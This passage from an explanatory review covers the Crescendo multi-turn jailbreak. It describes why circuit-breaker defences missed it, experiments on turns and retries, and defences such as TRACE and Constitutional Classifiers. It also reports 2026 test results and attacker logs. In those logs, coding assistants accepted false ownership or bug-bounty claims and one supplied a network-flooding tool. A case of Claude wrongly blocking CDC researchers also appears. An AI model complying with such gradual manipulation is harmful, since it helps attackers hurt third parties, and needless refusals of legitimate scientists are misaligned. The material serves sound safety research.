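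Many later papers only cite Crescendo. For example, *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 10,389 multi-turn prompts, mentions it as related work but compares its prompts with those of other collections. Other researchers run Crescendo as a standard test, and a smaller group builds on it, for example by training defences on Crescendo conversations. Researchers have also published many new multi-turn attacks. Zhang and colleagues built one from Crescendo and another attack, and it outperformed both on 19 of 21 models.

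### Why a single-turn defence missed it

The most detailed study of how Crescendo works also came from Microsoft. Bullwinkel and colleagues presented it as a workshop poster at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025. They attacked two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model: one with only ordinary safety training, and one that also had "circuit breakers", a defence that had worked very well against single-turn attacks.

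Circuit breakers act on a model's internal states. The model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, 4,096 in this case, which can be pictured as an arrow. Training on examples of harmful exchanges applies a penalty of max(0, cos θ), where θ is the angle between the model's arrow and the original model's arrow for the same text. The penalty falls to zero once the two arrows are at right angles. A second penalty discourages changes to the arrows for harmless text. The trained model should therefore respond normally to harmless requests but become incoherent when it starts to write something harmful. When the researchers asked for one of the forbidden texts directly, the protected model produced gibberish.

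Bullwinkel and colleagues then used PyRIT to run Crescendo on ten tasks, with 20 attempts per task and a limit of ten turns and ten backtracks per attempt. The judge model scored 54.2% of attempts against the protected model as successful. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for single-turn attacks not in the training data.

Those two rates come from tests with different tasks and ways of judging success, so they are only roughly comparable. A fairer comparison is with the unprotected model, against which Crescendo succeeded in 64.2% of attempts. Circuit breakers lowered that rate by ten percentage points. With at most 200 attempts per model, that drop is borderline evidence that they helped against Crescendo at all.

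The effect also varied greatly by task. Success on the firebomb task fell from 55.6% to 7.1%, while success on a firearms task rose from 52.9% to 62.5%. These rates aren't multiples of 5%, as they would be with all twenty attempts counted, so some attempts must have been left out.

To find out why the defence failed, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers applied to a model's internal states, to tell harmful from harmless text. They used 2,400 single-turn exchanges of each kind, and the probes classified more than 99% of tokens correctly in exchanges not used for training. The researchers then applied the probes to the final, harmful replies from five successful Crescendo conversations, keeping each reply the same but varying how much of the preceding conversation the model could see.

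As the researchers gave the model more of the conversation, the probes classified fewer tokens in the reply as harmful. The largest drop usually came when they added the second-to-last exchange, and with the whole conversation included, the model represented the reply as mostly benign. When they replaced the conversation with a blunt request for the same content, the probes classified far more of the same reply as harmful. Circuit breakers respond to internal states that resemble those of harmful single-turn exchanges, and Crescendo apparently keeps the model out of those states.

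A further experiment only partly supports the Crescendo paper's emphasis on the model's own words. The researchers prevented the model from using its earlier replies when it processed the final one. In some conversations, this made the final reply score as more harmful on the probes. In others it changed little, which suggests that the user's innocuous wording mattered more there than the model's earlier replies.

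These findings come from five conversations with one small model. The researchers also acknowledge that the probes may have detected some other difference between Crescendo conversations and the single-turn training examples, rather than how the model represents harm. Either way, a defence trained on single-turn examples could make the same mistake as the probes.

### Do the turns matter?

The same study casts doubt on whether an attack needs several turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues pasted each conversation, up to the last request, into a single message. The probes gave nearly identical readings, and the attack generally still worked. This isn't a practical shortcut, because the attacker would have to write the model's half of the conversation. But the result suggests that the model responds to the accumulated text, and that the turns serve mainly to get the model to write its part of that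 text.

Some of that text may be unnecessary too. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, deleted the earliest messages from successful attacks and sent the rest to the model in a new conversation, where it wrote new replies. On average, about half the messages were enough for the attack to succeed. The figure was 51% in the largest test, which included 111 successful five-turn attacks. The attacker may still have needed the deleted messages to discover the ones that worked. Wei and colleagues tested two newer attacks rather than Crescendo. Crescendo's requests often refer to the model's previous reply, so they might be harder to separate from it.

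Another possibility is that multi-turn attacks do well because they get more tries. An attacker who sends ten messages has ten chances to find a weak spot, so a fair comparison has to give single-turn and multi-turn attacks a similar number of messages.

Miah and colleagues tested both Crescendo and AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated single-turn attack that develops its own strategies. Against an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B, Crescendo succeeded on 74.2% of tasks, while AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 67.5% within three attempts and 90.8% within ten. On Qwen3-8B, another small model, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 95.8% within ten attempts and Crescendo on 89.2%. The comparison is inexact because the attacks used different judges and search methods. Both models were also easy targets, but the results suggest that an attacker who can make repeated attempts may not need a multi-turn conversation.

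Extra tries explain much less of Crescendo's lead over other multi-turn attacks. Zhang and colleagues first allowed each attack up to 50 interactions with the target, then cut the limit to ten and banned restarts. On GPT-5, Chain of Attack's success rate fell from 81.1% to 45.9% and X-Teaming's from 56.6% to 31.8%, while Crescendo's rate barely changed, from 24.1% to 24.8%. Under the tighter limit, when three judges had to agree on each success, Crescendo came first on three of the four models. On the fourth, GPT-5, it came second with 18.3%, behind X-Teaming's 25.2%.

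These results concern retries within a single run. Repeating the whole attack does help Crescendo, as the tests on Claude Opus 4.6 showed.

In MultiBreak, Song and colleagues report success within one, five and ten attempts. They found that some categories of harm that looked safe in single-turn tests were much more exposed in multi-turn ones, which is evidence that the format matters for at least some subjects. Their prompts are fixed in advance, so every model gets the same ones, but the attack can't adapt to the replies as Crescendo does. They also selected prompts partly for having worked on a panel of models, so a high success rate on MultiBreak is weak evidence of how often an ordinary multi-turn attempt would work.

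### Defences that read the whole conversation

If the attack works because of accumulated text, a defence has to account for that text without refusing everyone who discusses a sensitive subject at length. Two defences from 2026 have published success and refusal rates, unlike Microsoft's conversation-level filter.

TRACE, which Miah and colleagues at Texas A&M University and Amazon developed, trains the chatbot itself to assess the conversation before each reply. The model first looks for 11 signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or a claim of authority. It then argues for both an innocent and a malicious reading, and scores how plausible each is. It uses these to rate the risk from 1 to 5, which determines whether it answers fully, answers cautiously or refuses.

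The training data included 4,000 attack conversations, some produced by Crescendo, along with 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 that were harmless but touched on sensitive subjects. The researchers compared TRACE with several other defences on Llama-3.1-8B, including a multi-turn version of Self-Reminder, Meta's content filter Llama Guard 3, and STAIR, which trains a model to reason about safety but was designed for single prompts.

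| Defence | Crescendo success | Average success, seven attacks | Harmless sensitive requests answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Self-Reminder | 25.8% | 44.0% | 61.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 49.1% | 55.1% | 90.3% |
| STAIR | 10.0% | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| TRACE | 14.2% | 14.5% | 93.3% |

STAIR stopped slightly more Crescendo attacks than TRACE, but it failed to fully answer almost half of the harmless requests. Self-Reminder was also much more effective than the unprotected model's safety training alone, but it failed to fully answer a similar share of harmless requests.

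Training on Crescendo gave TRACE an advantage, although the test used different harmful tasks. Against two attacks that were absent from its training, it let through 20.0% and 19.2%, so it also helped against unfamiliar methods. The tests of harmless requests used only single prompts, so they don't show how often TRACE would wrongly refuse during a long, innocent conversation about a sensitive subject. TRACE also makes the model write about 250 extra tokens per turn in ordinary conversations, and roughly twice as many under attack.

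*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a set of filters that Anthropic designed for real traffic, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version checked the user's input and the model's output separately, and attackers got past it by eliciting replies that looked harmless on their own. The new version judges each part of the reply in the context of the conversation while the model is still writing. A lightweight probe of Claude's internal states screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a more capable classifier. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this adds only about 1% to the compute used on Claude Opus 4.

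In a month-long shadow deployment, a trial on real traffic that does not affect users, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The first version's rate was 0.38%. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries. The difference is probably small, because few people ask about such weapons. For the same reason, the overall rate can be low even if the rate for chemists and biologists is much higher. Cunningham and colleagues note that the probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did.

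Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to break the system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, and no attack that worked on all eight. The previous generation had 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, a rate that would have produced about four in the new test. The improvement is plausible, but it rests on very few vulnerabilities. The testers could use any method, so the result isn't a success rate for Crescendo. The test also didn't cover misinformation or hate speech, on which Crescendo did very well in 2024.

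Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal states than its output. The Microsoft study suggests caution about this claim, because ordinary-looking conversation was enough to make harmful text register as benign. Anthropic's probe may not share the weakness of Microsoft's single-turn probes, since it was trained on whole exchanges and is paired with an external classifier. Only a test with Crescendo could settle whether it does.

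Researchers also disagree about how to summarise a conversation. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) criticises several defences for reducing it to a single score, and instead uses four separate checks, three before the model replies and one afterwards. One of the criticised defences, TurnGate, reads the history and the proposed reply and blocks the first turn that would enable harm. Wei and colleagues found that TurnGate performed almost as well when training rewarded each decision only for its immediate result, rather than for everything that followed. A defence that reads a long history may therefore not need training that accounts for long-term results.

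### Exposure in 2026

Cisco published the broadest comparison of commercial models in May 2026. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from five companies with 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The multi-turn attacks used several strategies, including role-play and rephrasing refused requests, so the results are not Crescendo scores. SiliconANGLE (2026) listed the paired results for some of the models:

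| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

A low single-turn score doesn't guarantee a low multi-turn score. But all three Amazon models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-turn prompts. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, cut its multi-turn rate by almost 45 percentage points. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and instructions that a finished product might add, and they describe their design as comparative rather than causal. The gap between the two columns therefore can't be attributed to the extra turns alone.

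A second Cisco test, in July, involved the chatbots themselves and sounds closer to Crescendo. Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, citing the Wall Street Journal, that Cisco's researchers had gradually steered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini into giving information about biological weapons within five turns. Cisco doesn't appear to have published its own account of this test. The 88% success rate in the article's headline matches the May report's figure for Grok, which was not one of the three chatbots. Anthropic's red-teaming counted only detailed answers, so it is also hard to say whether the result conflicts with it without knowing how detailed the chatbots' answers were. The article also gives an example of the opposite failure, in which Claude blocked researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak.

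Evidence from actual attackers points to simpler methods. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August by Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, analysed prompt logs that attackers had left on computers running AI coding assistants. Talos found no sophisticated tricks. Attackers often just claimed to own the target system, or said the work was part of a security competition or a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. In many cases the model accepted this without further checks. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, one fraud operator stored a standing instruction to treat every target as approved, to avoid repeating the claim in each session.

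One of the logged conversations developed much like a Crescendo attack. A user with little programming knowledge asked for help stress-testing a home network, and the requests gradually revealed an operation to flood other people's systems with traffic from nearly 2,000 Android TVs. The model's objections grew stronger, but by then it had already supplied the basic tool. A defence that detects the pattern only near the end of a conversation could fail the same way.

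Cisco Talos studied attackers who were careless enough to leave their logs behind, and more skilled attackers may well use other methods. It also gave no overall success rate. Its findings show a gap in conversation-level defences, because some attackers split their work across several sessions and files. A filter that checks one whole conversation would still cover only a harmless-looking part of the project.
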